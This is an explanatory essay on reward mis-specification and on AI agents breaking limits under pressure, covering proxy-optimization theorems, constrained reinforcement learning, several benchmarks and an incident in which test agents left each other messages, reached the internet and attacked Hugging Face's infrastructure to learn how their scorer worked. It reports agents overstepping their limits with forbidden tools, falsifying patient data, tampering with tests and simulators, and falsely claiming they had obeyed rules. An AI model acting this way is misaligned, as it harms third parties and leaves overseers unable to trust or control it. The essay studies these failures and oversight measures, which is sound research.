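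A second theorem gives two conditions under which optimization eventually takes the human below any level of value they care to name. The first is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible to achieve or worse than that level. The second is that at least one ignored attribute can fall low enough. To see why, consider the achievable states that the human would find acceptable. One of them scores highest on the robot's objective. From there the robot can still lower an ignored attribute and use the freed resource to raise its score. The highest scores therefore lie outside the acceptable states, and a robot that keeps improving its score must eventually leave them.

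Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Because these compete for users' attention, the example caps the sum of their squares at 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each value at 5. If the designers reward only two of them, and none can fall below zero, those two end up at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell started the site with high diversity and well-being, and it ended up worse than it began whichever two attributes they rewarded.

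The theorem has gaps. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which people value happiness and beauty equally and can have about 3.3 units of each, or 4.25 units of one and none of the other. An optimizer that counts only happiness produces 4.25 units of it and no beauty. People who started with 3 units of each end up worse off, while those who started with 2 of each end up slightly better off, despite losing all the beauty. Neth also objects that the condition in the second theorem excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, though optimizing the wrong objective can clearly do harm in such cases.

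Neth proposes a simpler test. Optimization will eventually make things worse if the world now has some of an ignored good and every achievable state with the minimum of that good would be worse than the present. The original dock crew, with its 10 wasted hours, has a payoff of about 50. With no safety work and 100 hours of cargo, its payoff would be −100, so it meets the condition. If a dropped load wasted only 20 hours, the crew would go from 59 to 80 by abandoning safety work, and the condition would fail. The company can apply this test without knowing the best number of hours, because it only has to compare the present with a dock that does no safety work.

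The theorem was also far from practice when it appeared. The NeurIPS *Meta Review* (2020), which summarizes the referees' opinions, notes a concern about whether the results applied to real settings. The theorem's most important assumptions for safety are a shared resource and unlimited time.

### Objectives that count safety for too little

The manager who underestimates accidents doesn't ignore safety, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't cover her. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to objectives that include everything people care about but weigh some of it wrongly. It shows that an optimizer with such an objective still ends up on the Pareto frontier, where getting more of one thing means giving up some of another. But it can end up anywhere on the frontier, including the point that people like least.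 In the paper's example, an AI agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Depending on how it weighs them, it may serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

This result establishes that harmful objectives exist, but Cross and colleagues state that it doesn't show how likely they are. They expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned with what people want.

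Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the stronger claim that in a complex world, an objective based on outcomes would have to contain an impractical amount of information about people's preferences to be safe for a sufficiently capable agent to pursue. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour does no great harm, so the danger comes from the agent's competence. They imagine an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the grid triggers when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which makes outages rarer but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

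The basic version of Marklund and colleagues' proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A designer who had explained that a blackout in one city is bad would have to explain separately that a blackout in two cities is bad. They relax this assumption by letting the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Real AI systems generalize more widely, so they may need much less information.

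Other work suggests that the damage depends on the kind of error. Suppose the company picks the best-scoring crew out of thousands. If crews differ enormously in real performance and the scores contain only small errors, the winner is probably very good. If a few crews have scores that are far too high, the winner is probably one of them, and searching through more crews makes this more likely. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how strong optimization can stay useful, become useless or turn harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme real performance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes that imperfect measures do not always become harmful under stronger optimization.

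### Strength and persistence

An optimizer's *strength* is how close it gets to the highest score available, and its *persistence* is how long it keeps trying to raise that score. A strong manager could redraw the roster in one week and put all 100 hours into cargo. A weak one who moved six minutes a week from waste or safety work into cargo would reach the same roster in 400 weeks, or under eight years.

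Cross and colleagues describe strength by a number k. In one of their examples, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction that two trains are approaching. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to one of them turning, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. The agent's values match in the first three cases, but it gives the crash a value of 1. One formula for optimization multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by

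exp(k × the agent's value for that outcome)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the four outcomes start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25 per cent. It rises to 31 per cent when k is 1, to 70 per cent when k is 10 and to 99 per cent when k is 50.

In this formula, strength and persistence are interchangeable. Applying it ten times with k at 1 gives the same chances as applying it once with k at 10, because the exponents add. A market that favours cheaper firms only slightly each year can therefore push as far as a very aggressive owner, if nobody corrects the result in between.

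Outside the formula, a strong push and a slow one differ. If 30 hours of inspections disappear from the roster in a week, somebody will probably ask why, but nobody will ask about six minutes. As in the random walk, a slight push is hard to tell apart from ordinary variation. But a slow push also leaves people more time to discover their mistake. Neth points out that the theorem doesn't specify how long the harm takes to arrive.

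A weak optimizer may also be worse at finding waste. To end the paperwork delays, the manager may need a new computer system, which she can't introduce six minutes at a time, but she can easily shorten an inspection by six minutes. Small steps could then remove all of the safety work and none of the waste. A stronger optimizer would find the waste, but it would also find dangerous savings that small steps never reach. Marklund and colleagues' grid agent, for example, keeps passing its simulated tests by modifying the simulator.

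### Holding back, and changing the objective

Because the worst losses come near the end of the search, one remedy is to search less hard. If the mistaken manager chose the hours of safety work at random between 0 and 100, the company's payoff would average 30. If she picked at random from the half of the choices she rated highest, it would average 35. Picking from the highest-rated fifth would average less than 4, and taking her single highest-rated choice would give −7. Cross and colleagues recommend AI designs that pick at random from the highest-rated choices, called *quantilizers*, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016.

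Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", that limited optimization is better than none but unlimited optimization leads to catastrophe. They show that a suitable amount exists, but a designer still has to find it. A manager who knew how far to trust her estimates could correct them, and the company would get 60.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. The first requires the robot to leave unchanged every attribute that its objective ignores. The dock manager could then use the ten wasted hours to move cargo but could not cut the 30 hours of safety work, so any gain in her objective would be a real gain for the company. This remedy requires somebody to know which attributes to protect.

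In the second remedy, the human reviews the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new objective or switches it off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot could destroy a large amount of an ignored attribute for a tiny gain before the first review. The remedy works if the robot never destroys resources without using them, if it moves slowly compared with the reviews, and if each new objective contains the attributes that currently matter most for the resource they use. At the dock, one more hour of safety work prevents about 9.5 hours of expected loss when the crew already does 7 hours, 2.6 hours when it does 20, and slightly less than one when it does 30. A company that checked this regularly would reward safety work until the crew reached about 30 hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining both remedies leads to the best achievable state.

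Neth replies that the combination assumes the difficulty is already solved. To update the objective, the human must measure how much each attribute matters, and people use simplified objectives because they cannot measure that. He prefers the looser rule of watching whether things are getting better or worse overall and stopping when they get worse. He concedes that the effects may be delayed, which is often the main problem for safety.

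### Safety that survives an output-only objective

The proof of the first theorem depends on the optimizer being able to gain something by lowering an ignored attribute. Where it cannot, the attribute can remain intact even if no one protects it.

Some safety work also raises output. Suppose 12 of the crew's 30 safety hours go to greasing the cranes, and without grease the cranes would break down and the crew would lose more than 12 hours of cargo time. A manager who cares only about cargo will keep those 12 hours and drop the other 18. If every hour of safety work prevents accidents equally well, the weekly risk rises from 5 per cent to 30, which is still much better than certain disaster. But she will keep the greasing only if its benefit arrives soon enough for her to see it. In the workshop caught in the capability trap, output rose when the manager first cut maintenance.

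Other safeguards use nothing that the optimizer wants. A guard rail already bolted to the quay uses no crew-hours, so the manager gains nothing by removing it. A stronger optimizer might notice that the rail takes up space that could hold another row of containers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument to a very capable AI system that runs an economy and maximizes consumption, but whose objective leaves out something people need, such as fresh water or breathable air. The system cuts that good to its minimum because providing it uses resources. But if nobody yet knows how to produce the other goods without it, people survive until the system discovers how. So whether two goods share a resource can depend on how capable the optimizer is.

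Losses that come quickly also protect safety. The mistaken manager expects to drop a load about once every 20 weeks, but she drops one every two weeks, so within a couple of months she will know her estimate was wrong.

Suppose the accident is a thousand times rarer and a thousand times more damaging, like a fire that destroys the dock. The expected loss is the same for any number of safety hours, so she still chooses 7 hours and the true payoff is still −7. But the accident now happens once in 2,000 weeks on average, or about 38 years, and she believes it happens once in 20,000. She has a 77 per cent chance of going ten years without one. During those years her crew spends a third more time on cargo than a crew with 30 hours of safety work, so the company has good reason to hold her up as an example.

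### Working exactly at the limit

The company could instead require at least 30 hours of safety work a week and check the timesheets. If the timesheets are accurate, this protects the crew well, because the manager cannot cut safety work below 30 hours, however hard she pushes for cargo or badly she misjudges the risk. But she will not go above 30 either, since that would mean less cargo. The requirement is a *binding limit*, which keeps the optimizer from doing better on its objective, so it operates exactly at the limit.

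An error in the limit then matters much more. Suppose the timesheets overstate safety work by five hours. A relaxed crew that records 38 hours really does 33, and its weekly risk is under 4 per cent. The crew whose manager records exactly 30 hours really does 25, and its risk is 8 per cent. If the company presses all ten of its crews equally hard, the same error affects all ten. The worn nut on flight 261 likewise had no room for a measuring error once its wear reached the limit.

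The limit also applies only to the number of inspection hours, so the manager can give the inspections to her least experienced workers and keep the best ones on cargo, much as the worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model neglects whatever the employer doesn't measure. If an hour of inspection becomes half as effective, 30 recorded hours reduce risk only as much as 15 did before, and the weekly risk is 22 per cent.

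A company that doubts its measurements can set the limit higher than its best estimate. At the dock, requiring ten hours too many lowers the company's payoff by about 4 hours, while requiring ten too few lowers it by about 7. So if the timesheets may be wrong by five hours, a requirement of 35 is sensible.

A margin for error works only if the optimizer can't influence the size of the error. An extra five hours would allow for careless timekeeping, but not for a manager who fills in the timesheets herself. Marklund and colleagues compare the way their grid agent tampered with the simulator to reports of AI agents that changed the tests of their own code to get better scores. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies have the same weakness, and the two note that the robot must not hinder the human's ability to change its objective.

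## Whether AI agents under pressure cross their limits

Engineers can give an AI agent a limit like the dock manager's 30 hours of safety work and measure where it settles.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. *Constrained reinforcement learning* adds a second number, the cost, which counts harmful events such as collisions. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) traces the framework to a 1999 work by Altman. The aim is to

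maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the agent's policy, or rule for choosing actions. J(π) is the total reward it can expect, J_C(π) is the total cost it can expect, and d is the cap. A common training method, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, charges the agent a penalty λ for each unit of cost and maximizes

J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

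The penalty tends to rise while the agent exceeds the cap and to fall while the agent stays below it.

Suppose a warehouse robot travelling at v kilometres an hour delivers 10v − v² loads per shift and bumps into things v² times per shift on average. With no cap on bumps, its best speed is 5 kilometres an hour, which gives 25 loads and 25 bumps. Now suppose the cap is 4 bumps, and training penalises the robot λ loads per bump, raising λ when bumps exceed the cap and lowering it when they fall below. The robot's best speed is then 5/(1 + λ). It has about 6 bumps at λ = 1, so λ rises, and about 3 at λ = 2, so λ falls. The penalty settles at 1.5, where the robot drives at 2 kilometres an hour and averages exactly 4 bumps. An agent trained this way ends up at or near its cap whenever extra risk would earn it more.

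The cap also applies to an average. If the bumps happen independently and at random, a robot that averages 4 per shift will have more than 4 in 37 per cent of its shifts.

### How often trained agents exceed the cap

In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Safety violations added to a score, with a standard cap of 25 per episode. Robots trained for reward alone had high violation scores. Those trained with an adjustable penalty for violations roughly kept to the cap but earned less reward. Constrained policy optimization, a more elaborate method, limits the estimated violation score at each training step, but errors in its estimates let the score exceed the cap on most of the tasks.

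Later results are mixed. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports violation rates during training of 47 to 90 per cent on three simulated car tasks with the classical adjustable penalty, and 21 to 50 per cent with an improved version. In *TraCeS* (2025), the agents' average cost reliably fell below the cap of 25 during training.

Violations during simulated training matter little if they stop before anyone uses the agent, but some agents keep exceeding their limits after training. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested 12 trained agents on a simulated racing task, and only seven kept their average cost within the budget. The agents came from four training methods, so there were too few of them to rank the methods.

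*Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers that choose how long to wait before the next control signal. Longer waits save communication but risk losing control, much as longer greasing intervals saved work on the jackscrew. A pendulum controller was trained with an adjustable penalty and a violation budget of 1 per cent. Its best version, saved partway through training, broke the safety condition 8 per cent of the time. The final version broke it 43 per cent of the time, though this rate varied greatly between training runs. For a four-rotor drone, the rate rose from 35 per cent in the best version to 59 per cent in the final one. When the researchers added a separate mechanism that overrode unsafe choices, no such violations occurred.

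A limit can also be impossible to meet. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes controllers that had to keep a building within a comfortable temperature range at all times. Some test periods started outside that range, so no controller could avoid every violation. The penalty for violations rose to its maximum in all ten training runs. The learned controllers still broke the limit, even though they used more energy than similar controllers with a mild fixed penalty.

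The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against mistaking the penalty method for a hard safety filter. A penalty only lowers the agent's reward for breaking the limit, whereas a filter blocks the action.

### Language models with a forbidden shortcut

Many newer AI agents are *language models*, systems trained on large amounts of text, that can run commands, edit files and send messages. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but the limits on a particular job are usually written instructions, and nobody adjusts a penalty until the agent follows them.

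*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents break their instructions under pressure. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources. Each scenario is combined with six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines, financial losses or threats to replace the agent, for a total of 5,874 tests. The agent always has a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same job. The instructions forbid the harmful tool by name and describe the damage it would do. Both tools are simulated, and the safe one always returns an error that the agent cannot fix.

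The agent gets up to 12 turns to work on the task. If it has not used the harmful tool by then, or if it gives up, it receives a more urgent message from a more senior person. There are 12 such messages. The table gives, for six of the 12 models, the percentage of scenarios in which the agent used the harmful tool.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, and a harmless-sounding name for the tool |
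|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

The models understood the rule. When the researchers asked them whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, more than 99 per cent of their answers were no. But changing the tool's name greatly changed how often they used it, even though the warning about its effects stayed the same, so some of their caution apparently came from alarming words in the name.

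The rise from 18.6 to 46.9 per cent probably overstates the effect of pressure, because the agents under pressure also had more chances to fail. A test with pressure lasts up to 13 rounds, while the baseline covers only the first. If GPT-4o had a 4.7 per cent chance of using the harmful tool independently in each round, it would do so in 47 per cent of scenarios over 13 rounds, almost exactly the measured rate. The same calculation gives 39 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which actually reached 78, so the messages or the repeated errors must have changed its behaviour. It gives 38 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, which reached only 12. A fairer baseline would give the agent 12 further rounds with neutral messages.

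### Targets that honest work cannot reach

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents by giving them a performance target. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. One model treated the other 25 patients' test results as probable "data entry errors" and overwrote them with qualifying values.

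In a 2026 revision of the study, the rate of such violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25 per cent for nine of the 12 models. Each scenario had one version that ordered the agent to reach the target and another that only described the consequences of reaching it. The rates averaged about 33 per cent with the order and 29 per cent without it, so agents often broke rules even when they weren't ordered to reach the target. Both versions put the agent under pressure, so the study can't show how much of the misconduct the target caused.

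When later asked to judge their own records, most of the models classified most of their violations as unethical. Claude Opus 4.7 had zero failures in 40 scenarios, but this should be treated with the same caution as the shuttle's 24 safe flights, because it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 8.8 per cent.

More capable models were not consistently better or worse at keeping to their limits. Across 12 models, Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.10 between their results and scores on a public ranking of general ability, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few models. In Li and colleagues' tests, the larger of two related OpenAI models broke rules more often than the smaller one, 36 per cent against 29, but the more powerful of two Qwen models broke them less often, 29 per cent against 44.

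### Telling an agent to finish the job

Companies want agents that keep working without supervision, so they often instruct them not to stop until the task is done. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this instruction affects rule-following. The researchers built seven fictional organizations with staff lists, internal documents and chat messages, and wrote 97 scenarios in which an agent can't fully complete its task without breaking a rule. In one, a payment needs two signatures but has only one, and nobody is available to sign.

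Every agent attempted the same tasks with and without persistence. In the persistent runs, the agent was instructed to finish the work, and the software sent it back up to six times if it stopped early. In one version of each scenario, the agent had to look up the rule in an internal document, and in another, the user stated the rule with the task. The percentages are averages over 12 models with openly available parameters.

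| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| In an internal document | 32.2 | 43.6 |

This is better evidence about pressure than the rise in PropensityBench, because half of the added violations here happened before the software first sent the agent back. When Lee and colleagues sent agents back with only an automatic notice and no instruction to continue, violations hardly rose. Extra chances to commit violations therefore explain at most part of the effect.

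Where the rule appeared mattered more than persistence. In 98 per cent of the persistent runs that broke a documented rule, the rule had been on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of these runs, 89 per cent of the agents had written the rule in their reasoning. They usually gave the user's goal as the reason for overriding it. Rules in manuals therefore do little to restrain an agent that treats the user's request as more important, and most workplace rules are in manuals.

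Some agents also hid what they had done. Google's Gemma 4 26B claimed in 12 of 20 sampled violations that it had followed the rule. A manager who relied on the agent's reports would miss most of these violations.

Rule-breaking again varied widely between models. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 1 per cent of the documented rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 90 per cent. A low rate can also come from incompetence, as with gpt-oss-20b, which often failed to use any of the work tools. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and they created persistence through instructions rather than training.

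### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while taking a test, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

The test measured whether agents could find and exploit software weaknesses. An agent passed by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target program. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access.

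Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of the agents had been given, by mistake, tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. These agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, though some had recognized that it was outside their task.

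METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They did not need to steal the answers, because they had worked out within hours how to produce the flags. But they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flags in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

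METR inferred this motive from what the agents wrote, which may not fully reveal why a model acts as it does. It also had to rely heavily on AI tools, which it calls often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. But METR and OpenAI agree on the main point, that the agents were pursuing the test result. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's explanation, agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up, and turned increasingly to forbidden methods on tasks they couldn't solve.

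### A violation is not yet drift

A benchmark measures how often an agent crosses a limit in a fresh test. Drift would mean that the same agent, under the same pressure, crossed it more often or went further over time. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. Breaking a rule without consequence therefore won't make an agent more likely to break it again or go further, unless the agent keeps a record of what happened or developers use the results for further training.

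Both conditions may have played a part before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that faced an impossible spreadsheet task on 8 May and tried and failed to reach the internet. Within a week agents were leaving each other notes, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. In late June agents took control of a shared internal system, which OpenAI shut down on 5 July. Three days later, agents built a new message board. The research model behind most of the attack had been in training while agents had these notes and unintended internet access.

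The sequence looks like drift, since each stage went further than the one before and information from earlier crossings helped later agents. But the reports do not include how many agents met a similar obstacle in May and in July. Individual agents may have become more willing to break rules, or there may have been more agents, with more capable models and better information. This is also a single case, which investigators studied because it ended in an attack.

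In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues also looked for drift over long sessions, giving agents a goal and then exposing them to competing pressures. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), though every model drifted to some extent. The study tested whether agents kept to an assigned goal rather than a safety limit. PropensityBench runs for up to 156 turns, but each test stops at the first violation, so it can't show whether a second becomes more likely after the first.

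Successive models from the same developer could drift too, if training kept rewarding results and neglecting how agents achieved them. Li and colleagues compared nine older models with their successors on the same scenarios. The violation rate rose from 40 to 63 per cent between two versions of Grok and from 6 to 21 per cent between two versions of GPT. It rose in two of the other pairs and fell in five, all by amounts small enough to be chance. The average across all nine pairs rose from 31 to 33 per cent. Two models per family are too few to establish a trend, and developers change much more between models than the pressure for results.

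No study appears to have followed language-model agents for months under constant pressure and counted how often they crossed a safety limit. Rasmussen's claim about gradual migration therefore remains untested on these agents, though there is good evidence that pressure makes some of them cross limits immediately.

### Contrived tests and agents that know they are in one

These rates may not reflect ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to make agents fail. In PropensityBench the harmful tool is the only way to finish the job, and in Unfinished-Bench the task and the rule always conflict. Such conflicts may be rare at work. If one task in 1,000 contained one, an agent that broke the rule in 43.6 per cent of conflicts would do so about once in 2,300 tasks. Nobody has measured how often these conflicts occur at work, and Li and colleagues state that their benchmark cannot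 be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in use.

Details of the scenario also change the result. In two of Li and colleagues' scenarios, agents check experimental data against statistical thresholds. The agents manipulated the data in 67 per cent of runs when it was for a journal article, but in only 4.5 per cent when it was for a grant renewal. An average over 40 scenarios therefore depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers wrote.

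A model may also recognize that it is being tested. This could lower the measured rate of violations if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being watched. It could also raise the rate if the model treats the scenario as a harmless puzzle and the forbidden tool as the intended solution. The benchmark results do not show which effect is larger. Comparisons under matched conditions, such as Lee and colleagues' runs with and without persistence, are more reliable than the absolute rates, but they could also mislead if persistence changes how a model interprets the situation.

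The Hugging Face attack is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software and had removed some of their safeguards. But the target was a real company, and the agents knew they were in a test and attacked in order to pass.

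## Pressure on AI developers and on people who supervise AI agents

The people at OpenAI who set up the test behind the Hugging Face attack were under pressure too, because their company competes to build the most capable models.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are prone to the same drift into unsafe practices as NASA before the Challenger disaster, even if their staff are careful. They look for four mechanisms from disaster research at AI companies.

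| Mechanism | Example from an earlier disaster | Claimed counterpart at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule left engineers having to prove that a launch was unsafe | Commercial rivalry, and rivalry between the US and China, make safety work look like an obstacle |
| False assurance from past success | Each shuttle that returned made the next approval easier | A model passes its tests and causes no disaster, so the next one seems safe |
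| Structural secrecy | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant dealt with anomalies informally and did not report them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX for the FAA | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

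Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. Boeing had gradually given the software more authority and judged each change acceptable.

Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They accept that such cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. They did not measure drift at any AI company. Resignations by safety researchers and revisions to safety policies fit their theory, but they concede that these would also fit companies learning under difficult conditions.

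They propose a way to tell whether companies are learning or normalizing deviance. Companies that are learning should change their policies when new safety information arrives, while those normalizing deviance should loosen their policies when competitors act.

### Pressure, assurance and secrecy in the documents

Production pressure is the easiest mechanism to document because the companies describe it themselves. In a proposal reported on 1 December 2026, OpenAI called for common safety standards so that companies taking more precautions would not fall behind. It said that pausing its training had hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. One of its new safeguards, a monitoring system, adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20%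 compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's allegation that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

Pressure alone does not show that safety has suffered, since flying became safer over fifty years despite it. Barkett and colleagues say that the burden of proof at AI companies has shifted to people who urge caution. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2014 to 2018 and discuss AI races in general, so those three can't show how today's companies make decisions. OpenAI's recent documents place the burden on developers, at least on paper. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they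 continue any large training run of a certain kind. It said it was still working towards a full safety case of the sort that aviation and nuclear power use.

The evidence on false assurance is mixed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In it, OpenAI said it had considered earlier models safe because tests found them too weak to do such harm, which is better evidence than a record of safe releases. It added that developers may need strong safeguards against harms that have never occurred. However, under the framework, a model derived from one that tested below the danger threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to expect a large jump in ability. The shuttle engineers made a similar comparison when they judged new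 damage by earlier flights.

The clearest case of false assurance concerns *sandboxes*, the isolated computing environments in which companies test their models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety left, and the company placed its safety department under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reported in *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* that the company made the change to involve safety engineers earlier in decisions about models and launches. Barkett and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, a safety organization that can stop a release and reports outside the chain of command responsible for shipping products. Safety engineers who work alongside researchers will probably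 hear about problems sooner than an independent group would, but they may find it harder to refuse a launch.

In October OpenAI fired three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told reporters they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. If he is right, this differs from the secrecy Vaughan found at NASA, where information got lost without anybody suppressing it.

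### Outside evaluators

Barkett and colleagues consider the erosion of oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms. But outsiders had little access to AI companies to begin with, so there was little outside oversight to erode. Outsiders' access has grown since the summer of 2026, though companies still grant it voluntarily and largely set its terms.

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, went furthest. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). It gave up the right to block their publications, though it can still ask them to remove some kinds of information, such as customer data. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

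Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses its right to explain publicly what limited its work. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training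 run of one kind, which OpenAI acknowledged was narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for about six weeks, and Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often choose which employees the assessors talk to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise, and notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An airline regulator would make that check, and it is the one that could reveal drift.

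Better access would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply outside the test settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### Commitments that loosened

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its requirements for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unprotected model would limit how much its own safeguards could reduce the risk. This is a fair point, since refusing to explain something dangerous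 achieves less if anyone can ask another company's model.

The clause nevertheless ties OpenAI's accepted limit to the behaviour of its least careful rival. Its condition on overall risk also applies to each adjustment separately. Suppose ten developers have such a clause and one of them releases a dangerous model. If the other nine relax their safeguards in turn, each adding a seemingly trivial 2 per cent to the existing risk, the total risk rises by about 20 per cent. The rule that let Alaska Airlines lengthen maintenance intervals by 10 per cent at a time had the same gap. But OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders can watch for it.

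Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause and of another change in the same revision, which ended mandatory tests of models' ability to persuade people. OpenAI wrote in the framework that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI also tightened some rules in the revision, making AI that speeds up AI research a separate category and paying more attention to models that might act against their developers' wishes. A forum commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the new version clearer but not much of a commitment.

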